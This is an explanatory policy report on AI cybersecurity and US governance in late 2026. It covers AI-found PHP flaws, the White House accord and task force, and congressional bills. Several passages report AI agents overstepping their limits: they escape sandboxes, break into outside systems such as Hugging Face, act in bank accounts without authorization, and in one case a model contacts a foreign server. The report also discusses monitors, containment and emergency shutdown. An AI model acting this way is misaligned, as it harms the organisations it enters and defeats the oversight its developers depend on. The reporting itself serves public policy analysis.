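They changed their minds because of AI tools. A researcher at the security company Calif reported both flaws on 11 August, after reviews of PHP with tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same flaws in their own audits. *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (Forlini, 2026) credits OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a key role. The same model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so a model can be very useful for finding flaws even if it can't take over a well-secured network alone.

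*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but the margin was probably small, because when several groups find the same flaw within months, an attacker with similar tools could find it too.

Calif also gave away the secret early by accidentally publishing a video of its attack working. Another company released the repaired software hours before everyone else could get it, and an attacker could compare the repaired and old versions to find the flaw.

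#### Could a hospital have patched in time?

The PHP flaws can be used to compare how long an attacker and a defender need. Suppose a hospital used PHP for its appointment-booking website. Cantwell and Rounds estimate that organizations in general take weeks or months to patch, and a hospital with few technicians might well be slower. The last two rows of the table apply this estimate to two imaginary hospitals, one that needs four weeks and one that needs three months.

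| Date | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 11 August | A researcher reports both flaws | 71 before |
| 17 October | First known attempts to attack | 4 before |
| 21 October | PHP releases the patches | 0 |
| 24 October | Attackers run commands on decoy servers | 3 |
| 29 October | CISA's deadline for federal agencies | 8 |
| 18 November | The four-week hospital finishes | 28 |
| 21 January 2027 | The three-month hospital finishes | 92 |

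*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, which was 67 days after the report to PHP. No hospital could have patched by then, however well it was run. *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the successful attacks a week later hit servers that a researcher had set up to attract hackers. After those attacks, the faster hospital would have been exposed for another 25 days and the slower one for another 89.

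Attackers do not break into every exposed server. The decoy servers had an unusual setup that made the attack easier. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses trying to exploit the flaws in five days. It found no mass exploitation by 26 October, because nobody had published an attack that worked reliably on ordinary PHP servers. The hospital could also have taken its booking site offline, as many governments did with theirs, and taken bookings by telephone for a few days.

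A hospital with very old software would be worse off than either example. PHP's developers patched only versions 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

The example also concerns a hospital's booking website. An attacker who took over the site could steal data from it and might use it to get further into the hospital's network, but would still need to take further steps to reach equipment such as a ventilator.

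### Did AI cause the November outages?

In mid-November, a series of failures hit American services that millions of people use. Microsoft 365 went down on Thursday 12 November, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted takeoffs nationwide for hours. Several large banks had trouble the following Monday. Apple, United Airlines and the NSA also had problems.

The FBI published its ARTEX alert on the day flights stopped, and many people suspected an AI-enabled attack. *What is ARTEX?* (Stanton, 2026) found no evidence linking the outages to ARTEX. One real attack did occur that week, separate from the outages. Hackers used a flaw in a service called Optimizely to put malicious code on websites belonging to at least 178 organizations.

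Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, told House members that the outages were separate failures from maintenance and technical changes. Rubio also said that no hostile actor was involved. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes both men and gives the causes that had been announced:

- At the FAA, workers replacing copper wire with fiber optic cable flooded the network with more data than an older system could handle.
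- JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.
- Apple blamed an internal update.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Clayton told Fox Business that defenders were using AI to find vulnerabilities faster than ever, and that institutions were taking systems down to patch them on a much larger scale. Some systems did not come back up as expected. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress much the same thing.

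This explanation is plausible for some of the outages but not for the FAA's, because replacing a cable is not patching a flaw that AI found. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything. On the evidence so far, AI did not attack these services. It probably added to the rush of patches that caused some of the failures, though the companies have not published enough to show which.

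If a hurried update can take a bank with thousands of engineers offline, a hospital that patches in three days instead of four weeks also risks an outage.

### How AI helps defenders

Defenders can use the same skills, and they have some advantages. A software company can scan its own code before selling it, while an attacker often can't see the code. Programs such as Project Glasswing also give defenders early access to the best models. James Sullivan, who directs cyber research at the Royal United Services Institute in London, saw the PHP episode as a good example of AI finding serious flaws and people working together to repair them.

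AI can find software flaws and also write patches for them. In the final of a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, the teams' AI systems found 54 planted vulnerabilities and patched 43 of them without human help. Models have improved a lot since then.

A hospital can also protect itself before a patch exists by using a filter that examines incoming requests and blocks dangerous ones before they reach the server. CrowdSec had such a filter running against the PHP attacks 3 hours and 47 minutes before PHP released a patch. Filters can miss some dangerous requests, but they need much less testing than a change to the server, so they would considerably shorten the exposure in the hospital example.

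Much of the remaining delay comes from testing and installing the patches. Arun Sundararajan, a professor at New York University, told ABC News that detection had improved dramatically but correction had not sped up to match. Over the next few years, this gap will probably favor attackers where equipment is old and staff are few, as in many small hospitals and local utilities. Large technology companies may gain the advantage instead, because they can automate repairs as well as detection.

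Basic precautions still help against AI-enabled attacks. The British institute recommends regular updates, strict control over who can log in, and good records of network activity. A second login step might have kept the criminals out of Change Healthcare, and an AI agent with only a stolen password would face the same obstacle.

### How much of Young's warning had come true

Young was right that attackers could use AI to break into important organizations. By December 2026 they were already doing so with free software and cheap models, and their targets included the energy and healthcare sectors.

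Young's warning about hospitals is still a forecast, but an AI-enabled attack that disrupts care across many of them would not require any new ability. The Change Healthcare attack began with a stolen password and spread through ordinary company systems, and AI agents have now done this kind of work in real attacks.

The forecast about electric grids is less certain. The best evidence is a test in which a model successfully attacked a simulated industrial network in 3 of 10 attempts, with no one defending it. A real grid has operators who would notice an attack and crews who can close switches by hand to restore power, as they did in Ukraine. An attacker could use AI to hack the office computers and leave the last stage to human specialists, so a government that already employs such specialists is most likely to succeed first.

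## 29 September to December 2026: what the White House did next

Three days after Young wrote to Rubio, President Trump had a private, late-night dinner with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. *White House to convene Trump, Johnson and AI leaders Tuesday* (2026) reports that it was their first one-on-one meeting and followed weeks of public disagreement over how dangerous AI was. The commentator Armstrong Williams took the dinner as a sign that the president was listening to a wider range of people. If so, it had little effect on what Trump said in public, since two days later he promised never to stifle the technology.

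Other company heads had been at the White House on 24 September, the day of Young's letter. ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) reports that the chief executives of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia attended a state dinner there for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. The companies already had ample access to Trump, but Young was asking for something more routine and regular.

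### The lunch on 29 September

The executives returned on Tuesday 29 September for lunch with Trump, Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson. The lunch followed a weekend of news about AI agents getting into outside systems, including some in the public sector, and OpenAI had just stopped rolling out a new model over safety concerns. Gold (2026), in *AI panic clouds more Washington meetings*, still expected the White House to celebrate the executives rather than reprimand them, and did not expect strict regulation to be high on the agenda.

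Johnson had told reporters two weeks earlier that the lunch would be about the companies' responsibility for safety and "what role, if any, the government has to play". He wanted the companies to regulate themselves, and he opposed a moratorium on AI development because he thought the country would lose its lead over China. The day before the lunch, he described the fears about AI as a Chinese psychological operation.

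Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, by then part of SpaceX, signed an accord with Trump. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day. ABC News had also expected Alex Karp of the software company Palantir to attend.

Afterwards Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Amodei was more guarded, saying that the risks were real and that how to address them was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump also said the companies would do more for towns with data centers, for example by supporting local schools or reducing energy costs.

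Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that Vance spoke that day in favor of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In April, he had phoned some of the same executives in alarm. At the launch of a government chatbot, Rubio said people might soon be able to use it to apply for a first passport online.

### Cairncross on AI inside infrastructure

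Before attending the lunch, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross answered questions at an event held by USTelecom, a trade group for telephone and broadband companies. His remarks were closer to Young's subject than anything Trump said that day. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reports that the government was working with infrastructure operators to get AI models into each sector as quickly as possible, so the operators could use them to secure their systems. Cairncross believed the work was going well and credited "the Mythos moment" in the spring with giving it a clear direction.

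He also warned chief executives that they should know which AI agents are running on their systems and in their supply chains, who authorized them, and what they can access. This is good advice because an attacker who takes control of an agent also gets its permissions. If a hospital lets an agent update its servers, for example, the attacker could update them too, perhaps without stealing a password.

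Finally, Cairncross wanted incentives for replacing old systems that manufacturers no longer support, which he called a less "sexy" part of the job. Replacing them may be the most useful part for small hospitals and utilities, whose oldest machines may never get a patch. He did not say how much the incentives would cost or who would pay.

Officials were therefore already talking to infrastructure operators when Young asked for regular discussions, but those talks went through Cairncross's office and other agencies and were mostly about how to use AI for defense.

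### The accord

Trump posted the one-page accord on social media that evening. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The term "super intelligence" is a little misleading here. Researchers usually use it to mean a future AI far more capable than any person, but Trump uses it for AI in general, and the accord covers the companies' current models. On the same day, he signed an executive order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

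Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls on its models
2. a team inside the company to check those controls
3. an independent external auditor to assess whether they work
4. a committee of the board of directors to read the reports of both the internal and external auditors.

The arrangement closely resembles how publicly traded American companies handle their accounts, which also involves internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee of independent directors. But AI has nothing comparable to the rules and enforcement behind financial audits. The law requires public companies to have all three safeguards, auditors check the accounts against detailed standards, federal regulators inspect the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

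The fourth layer might have made a difference at OpenAI. Basu notes that during Altman's speech on 29 September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If an auditor had taken those warnings straight to the board, the directors could have overruled the executives. But the auditor would have had to hear about the warnings, and the directors would have had to be willing to slow down a profitable company.

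#### Does anything enforce it?

Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the accord creates no legally binding rules. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that hired no auditor would embarrass itself and annoy a president whose administration had forced Fable off the market in June, which gives companies a real but unpredictable incentive to hire one.

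The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might also be able to act if companies break these promises. It can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy and security as deception. But these promises are probably too general to support such a case.

According to the accord, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law "over time". Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks was much happier with it and praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" for safety.

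Outside experts disagreed in much the same way. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. His colleague Robin Jia did not want to rely so heavily on self-policing, and expected incidents like the recent break-ins to have worse consequences as models improved. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, thought only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risk.

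Jia and Pascal have the stronger case so far. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to, and the summer's break-ins happened anyway. But the other steps could still help, and Congress was not about to pass the regulation that Pascal wanted.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump had said at the lunch that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole effort, and that he would soon name someone to oversee the accord. On Sunday 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. The task force is to coordinate the federal government's work on AI, and it reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the post but does not mention an executive order or any other legal document behind the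 task force.

#### Who is on it

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. He is a lawyer who led the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, in Trump's first term, so he knows internal controls and outside auditors well. He was new to intelligence work, and the Senate Intelligence Committee, on which Young sits, had held his confirmation hearing only in July.

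Fortune names three other members:

- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC
- Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the Pentagon
- Scott Kupor, the head of the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal hiring.

Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vance and Bessent. Carter's title gives only Clayton as leader, but Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, says Ferguson leads the task force with him.

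As an intelligence chief, Clayton has some advantages in this job, including access to the secret intelligence that Hersman wanted to share with AI companies through a fusion center. But the intelligence agencies have little day-to-day contact with hospitals or local utilities, and Fortune's list includes neither CISA nor CAISI. Both may still take part, since the list is plainly incomplete.

#### What it has to decide

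The task force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do about them. Wasinger and Yang (2026) write in *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense* that its subjects reportedly include how companies should report AI incidents and how Washington should respond. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement on 4 October, or later if Trump set a later start date in a formal document.

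The question about incidents matters most for Young's warning. Banks had raised it in May, and the summer's break-ins made an answer more urgent.

### The December meeting and the external auditor

On 3 December, just over nine weeks after the companies signed the accord, task force members met representatives of all six to discuss how to carry it out. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* gives the dates the White House announced afterwards. The last row of the table adds the task force's own deadline, counted from 4 October.

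| Date | What is due |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | The companies announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for those controls are in place |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent committee of each company's board meets to review compliance, if the company meets its aim |
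| 1 February 2027 | The task force reports |

The companies had four weeks to hire an auditor. That is enough time to sign a contract, but few organizations have experience with this work. METR's investigation at OpenAI in the summer covered a single incident. Monitoring every model a company makes requires far more people and continuous access.

The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the auditors start by the end of December but the minimum standards are not due until a month later. At first, an auditor may not know which standards a company must meet. The White House called them "internal standards", which suggests that the companies will write them. In that case, an auditor could confirm that a company follows its own rules but not judge whether those rules are good enough. The task force could fix this by publishing a common minimum for all six.

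By 1 February the task force will have at most a month of audits to learn from. It could describe how the companies set the system up, but it would be too early to judge whether the system works.

#### Which dangers the controls address

The White House said the controls should monitor whether models behave as intended in critical areas and ensure they "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This is clearly a response to break-ins like the one at Hugging Face. The White House's wording does not limit the promise to models that a company plans to release. If the companies also apply it to models in testing, it would fill a gap in the reviews under Executive Order 14409, which cover only models nearing release.

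Young had warned about a different problem, people who use AI to attack hospitals and electric grids. An auditor at OpenAI or Google can do only a little to stop them. The auditor might check that the company blocks customers who ask for help with hacking, but the criminals using ARTEX mostly relied on DeepSeek, which did not sign the accord and is not due to get an American auditor.

The meeting on 3 December touched on one danger of the kind Young had in mind. AI companies had recently made discoveries in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers, passwords and medical records secret. The task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", which does not rule out a slower or narrower one. Officials and developers were comparing what they knew about a new risk to the country's systems,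 which is roughly what Young wanted them to do regularly.

### What people wanted from the task force

Some on the right were sympathetic to the task force. Around the time of its first meeting in mid-October, the conservative site RedState published *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (Christoph, 2026). The article presents the task force's job as reining in AI without giving up the American lead.

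Rob Wasinger and Jianli Yang also accepted the task force but thought it should be much more ambitious. Wasinger worked at the State Department in Trump's first term, and Yang is a fellow at the Center for the National Interest, a foreign policy think tank. They argued that the government should prepare a last-resort defense now because nobody knows how close the world is to an AI catastrophe. Their plan has three parts.

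The first is early warning. Companies would have to report incidents, independent monitors would watch for dangerous behavior, and infrastructure operators would report what they saw. Whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation and rewarded in proportion to the danger they exposed. Wasinger and Yang insisted that the government needs its own technical experts so that it does not have to rely on what the industry tells it.

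The second is an emergency shutdown. Data centers have backup generators, so cutting off their electricity would not be enough. Operators would have to be able to turn off the machines directly on a lawful order. Chips would have built-in features to confirm their location and disable them. To prevent abuse, Congress would define in advance what could trigger a shutdown. Each order would expire automatically, and the courts and Congress would review it.

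The third is a way to cut dangerous foreign AI off from American networks, and an emergency channel to Beijing. The United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents during Xi's visit in September, though Trump said soon afterwards that he saw little reason to cooperate much while America was ahead.

Wasinger and Yang were thinking of extinction, and the shutdown makes most sense against a very large AI system that has escaped control. It would do little for a hospital attacked by a criminal running a cheap model on a few rented computers, since there may be no data center worth shutting down. The early warning system would help in both cases and is the part closest to Young's request, although mandatory reports go well beyond what he asked for. Wasinger and Yang conceded that the task force could not build all this in 120 days. They wanted it to design the system, propose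 the laws and begin the technical work.

The accord's critics also have reason to be unhappy with the task force. Its most visible work so far has been setting dates for a voluntary agreement, and it has announced no penalty for missing them. Because it reports to the president, it is also unlikely to recommend rules he has promised not to impose. It might recommend mandatory incident reports, which would limit what companies can build much less than licensing would.

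### How this compares with what Young asked for

| | Young's request | Lunch on 29 September | Super Intelligence Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who convenes | The NSC, whose staff Rubio directs | Trump | Clayton |
| Who attends | Federal officials, leading AI developers and cybersecurity experts | Company heads, Trump, Vance, Johnson and Cairncross | Senior officials, with the accord's six companies on 3 December |
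| How often | Regularly | Once | No published schedule, and a report due after 120 days |
| Part for the NSC | Central | None known | None known |
| Infrastructure operators | Threatened by the attacks he described, but not on his list of participants | None among the people named | Trump promised to consult them, but the White House named none at the December meeting |
| Main subject | AI threats to national security, including attacks on infrastructure | Self-policing and the race with China | The risks and opportunities of AI, and the government's role |

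The task force gave Young part of what he wanted. Senior officials now had a place to meet AI developers about security, and they had used it. On paper, it is better than his proposal in two ways. It has to produce recommendations, which a series of discussions might never do. Trump's list of groups to consult also includes infrastructure providers, which is useful because hospitals and utilities know better than any AI company how long they need to install a patch.

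The White House's response differs most from Young's request in how long it lasts. Young wanted discussions that would continue as the models changed, and a new model can appear within weeks of a report. Nothing announced by early December requires the task force to keep meeting the companies after 1 February. The audits should continue, but their reports go to each company's board, and the White House has not said that officials will see them.

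Cybersecurity experts are also missing from the groups Trump promised to consult: consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies. Some may take part through one of these groups. If none do, the task force would have to rely on the developers or on government specialists to explain how serious a new hacking ability is.

Fortune's account of the announcement does not mention the NSC or Rubio. The task force reports to the president and his chief of staff, so its findings do not have to pass through the NSC. They could still reach the council through the Director of National Intelligence, who advises it on intelligence.

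### No public reply to the letter

By early December, no reply from Rubio or the NSC had become public, nor had any comment from Young on the accord or the task force. Officials sometimes answer senators privately, so Young may have received a reply that was not made public.

There is no evidence that Young's letter led to any of these steps. Johnson was already talking about the lunch in mid-September, more than a week before Young wrote. At the lunch, Trump promised an overseer for the accord, and he named Clayton five days later. Fortune connects the task force with the lunch and does not mention Young. At most, the letter was one of many signs that Republicans were becoming uneasy about AI that autumn.

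The choice of Clayton made it easier for Young to question the person in charge, because the Director of National Intelligence, unlike a National Security Advisor, appears regularly before the Intelligence Committee, sometimes in closed session. Young could ask Clayton at one of those hearings whether the meetings with developers will continue after the report, and whether anyone from a hospital or a power company will attend.

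## What Congress proposed: bills and further letters

While Young was asking for talks, other members of Congress, including several Republicans, were drafting bills that would bind AI developers. The most detailed bill began in early June as a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

The draft covered subjects ranging from fraud to data centers' energy use. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found that the draft included text from Young's Future of AI Innovation Act, the bill with Cantwell that would give CAISI a permanent basis in law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reproduces Obernolte and Trahan's draft, which goes well beyond that bill with sections on transparency, outside audits and whistleblower protection.

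On 23 July, a week after Hugging Face announced its break-in, Obernolte introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases' *What They're Saying* describes the bill as an updated version of the draft's Commerce Department provisions. The bill had five original cosponsors, including Trahan and Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

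### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill would apply to any company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Larger companies would have more duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) sets these out in three tiers. Companies in each tier would also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties |
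|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government, and hire an independent auditor every year |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Keep a licensed outside organization that continually assesses whether the safeguards are adequate |

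A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the detailed rules and license the outside assessors. Roll Call reported in September that Trahan said this would put AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it" rather than inside the national security agencies. Young preferred the National Security Council, whose papers the public can't request.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give assessors a reason to be strict. An assessor would lose its license if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned the company and the company had ignored the advice. Nothing announced so far under the White House accord puts similar pressure on auditors. But the accord is much faster, since its signers have to hire auditors by 31 December, while the bill would give companies at least a year after it became law.

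It is unclear what counts as adequate. An assessor would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could easily disagree about a model that speeds up drug research but also makes hacking easier.

#### Would it cover attacks on hospitals?

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do something specific, such as give help with a cyber weapon when that help is not publicly available, or carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

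An attack that disrupted care at hundreds of hospitals could meet that definition, but one that closed a rural hospital for a week might not. The bill also regulates developers rather than the people who use their models, and the Commerce Department would have trouble collecting a fine from DeepSeek. So the bill would do little about criminals running ARTEX on a Chinese model.

It would do more about accidents at American companies. Developers would have to report any loss of control over a model, which probably includes the Hugging Face attack, even though nobody died in it. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules would be up to $1 million per violation per day. A company that hid one incident for a month could owe about $30 million, which the largest developers could afford.

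The size limits may also become too high over time. Developers keep finding ways to train good models with less computing power, so a model as capable as Mythos could one day fall below the limits. Because the Under Secretary could raise the limits but not lower them, Congress would have to amend the law to cover such a model.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a company was only developing or using internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days and require a written finding, with a new one for each renewal. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. It could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. After that, it could go to court.

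In June, Lutnick gave Anthropic 90 minutes and no specific details of the danger. Under the bill, he would have had to state his reasons and the conditions for lifting the order. He would also have struggled to show an imminent catastrophe, given Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do what the jailbroken Fable could. The bill's orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but a future Secretary might still use export controls by giving a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign rival.

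#### The containment amendment

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add language on AI containment to the FRONTIER Act after the Hugging Face attack, and hoped a committee would take up the bill in September. Kelley (2026) reported the proposal in late August in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

The bill needed something like this. Its list of what a company's safety framework must cover includes protecting model weights and responding to incidents, but does not mention keeping agents inside their test environments. OpenAI could have protected its model weights well against theft and still failed to contain its own agents.

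### The other bills

Members of both chambers had at least four other proposals for frontier models.

| Proposal | Leading sponsors | What it would do | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kill switch" bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican), House | Require a way to shut down powerful models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Unveiled in July |
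| SAFE AI Act | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican), House | Require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, with emergency powers | Outline released on 19 November |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat), Senate | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Sponsors asked for a vote in September |
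| Thune–Klobuchar bill | John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), Senate | Still under negotiation | Talks stalled in late September |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presents the Lieu–Moran bill as a direct response to the attack on Hugging Face. A kill switch controlled by the developer would help with a model running on the developer's own computers, but not with copies that other people had already downloaded.

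Hawley thought the administration was already informally doing some of the testing in his bill, and he wanted to make sure it continued. He and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026).

The Thune–Klobuchar bill had the best-placed sponsor, because Thune, as majority leader, largely decides what the Senate votes on. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, was also working on it. The sponsors had not released a text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a Senate draft that was probably this one. Under the draft, AI companies would owe the public a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The government could block unsafe models, and federal law would override state AI laws.

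That would have been a major change for a party whose leader had just called the issue a hoax. But Cruz and Klobuchar told Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) that the talks were at a standstill and that no committee would act before the November elections. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

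The House was also slow to act on AI bills. Committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act was probably not one of them, since Subramanyam was still hoping in late August for a committee session.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. Any bill that has not passed both chambers before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

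### Should federal law override state laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating frontier AI developers. Congress can override such laws (preemption) or set a minimum standard and let states add stricter rules. Members who agreed on audits and incident reports often disagreed about which to do.

The June draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper thought it could override all three states' frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that it would leave the Illinois law in place.

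Supporters of a single national rule mostly worry about a patchwork of state laws. A company trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it might have to satisfy several states with different definitions and deadlines. The strictest large state could end up setting the rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. The Bloomberg Government opinion article *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* adds that a national framework would help the United States shape standards abroad. Young made a similar argument in 2025.

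Opponents don't trust Congress to replace the state protections it would remove. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". In their September letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its allies asked instead for a strong federal floor that states could build on.

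Some conservatives also objected. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, ruled out a federal override. Maloy wanted Utah to be able to set its own safeguards, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Her bill with Jacobs and Beyer would let every state do so.

In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who had questioned the legality of the Fable suspension, called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety that anyone had proposed. But he thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

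The FRONTIER Act addresses much of that objection. It would override state rules for developers only on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people and businesses use AI, protect children, and enforce their general laws. Their attorneys general could choose to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the federal rules. The official summary does not mention the draft's three-year limit, though Roll Call still reported one in September.

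A single national rule makes more sense for frontier models than for most of AI, because an escaped agent or a stolen model is equally dangerous in every state. But if the bill overrode state laws as soon as the president signed it, developers could be free of the state duties for a year before they had to publish a federal safety framework. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force until the federal requirement begins.

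### More letters to the White House

On 24 September, the same day Young wrote, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, announced a letter to Trump, who was meeting Xi. Its members wanted the United States and China to coordinate on AI safety, including testing and incident reports. They also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled cyber activity against American critical infrastructure. The threat of such consequences may deter a government, which has embassies and exports to lose, but it works less well on an unidentified criminal gang.

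Two Democratic senators took up the secret review framework again in October. They asked how much the industry had influenced it, according to *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026). They had reason to ask, because the leading developers had commented on a draft.

#### Cantwell and Rounds on testing

Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, who had both worked closely with Young, made the most specific requests. On 13 October they wrote to Michael Kratsios and Jay Clayton, who by then chaired the White House's AI task force. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the letter, which cited revelations that OpenAI's staff had missed hundreds, and possibly tens of thousands, of sandbox escapes and break-ins over several months.

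The senators wanted CAISI to lead the writing of measurable safety and security standards. These would cover automated attacks on critical infrastructure, and also the security of the places where companies build and test their models. They wanted CAISI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories to test models for:

- advanced hacking skills
- help with biological or chemical weapons
- threats to critical infrastructure
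- attempts to escape from a sandbox or break other rules without being told to.

They also wanted universities, independent researchers and qualified private companies to take part in the testing. Developers now choose the few organizations that do most of the outside work. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told a Senate subcommittee in September that OpenAI invited METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He also said that OpenAI tightly controls who can see its unreleased models. Nondisclosure agreements limit what the investigators can discuss. Painter warned that companies now rely largely on other AI systems to watch their agents, because the agents are too fast and numerous for people to monitor.

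More testers would make it harder for a company to pick a friendly one. They would also create more opportunities for someone to steal a model or its secrets, so the government would have to vet each tester carefully.

#### Cantwell and Rounds on defense

Their second letter, on 17 November, went to Clayton alone and was mostly about defense. It cited the PHP flaws and the data leaks in Japan, as well as reports of unauthorized AI agents in bank customers' accounts and a Chinese model that tried to contact a server in China. The Senate Commerce Committee published the full text.

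First, the senators wanted AI tools that continually look for vulnerabilities, write and test patches, and block attacks in the meantime. They insisted that the tools reach hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as large technology companies. Federal websites, widely used internet software and defense suppliers would get priority.

Second, the senators wanted security standards for the defensive agents. An agent that can repair a hospital's software can also damage it, so they asked for continuous monitoring, independent tests and limits on what agents may access. The standards would also have to deal with the risks of foreign models.

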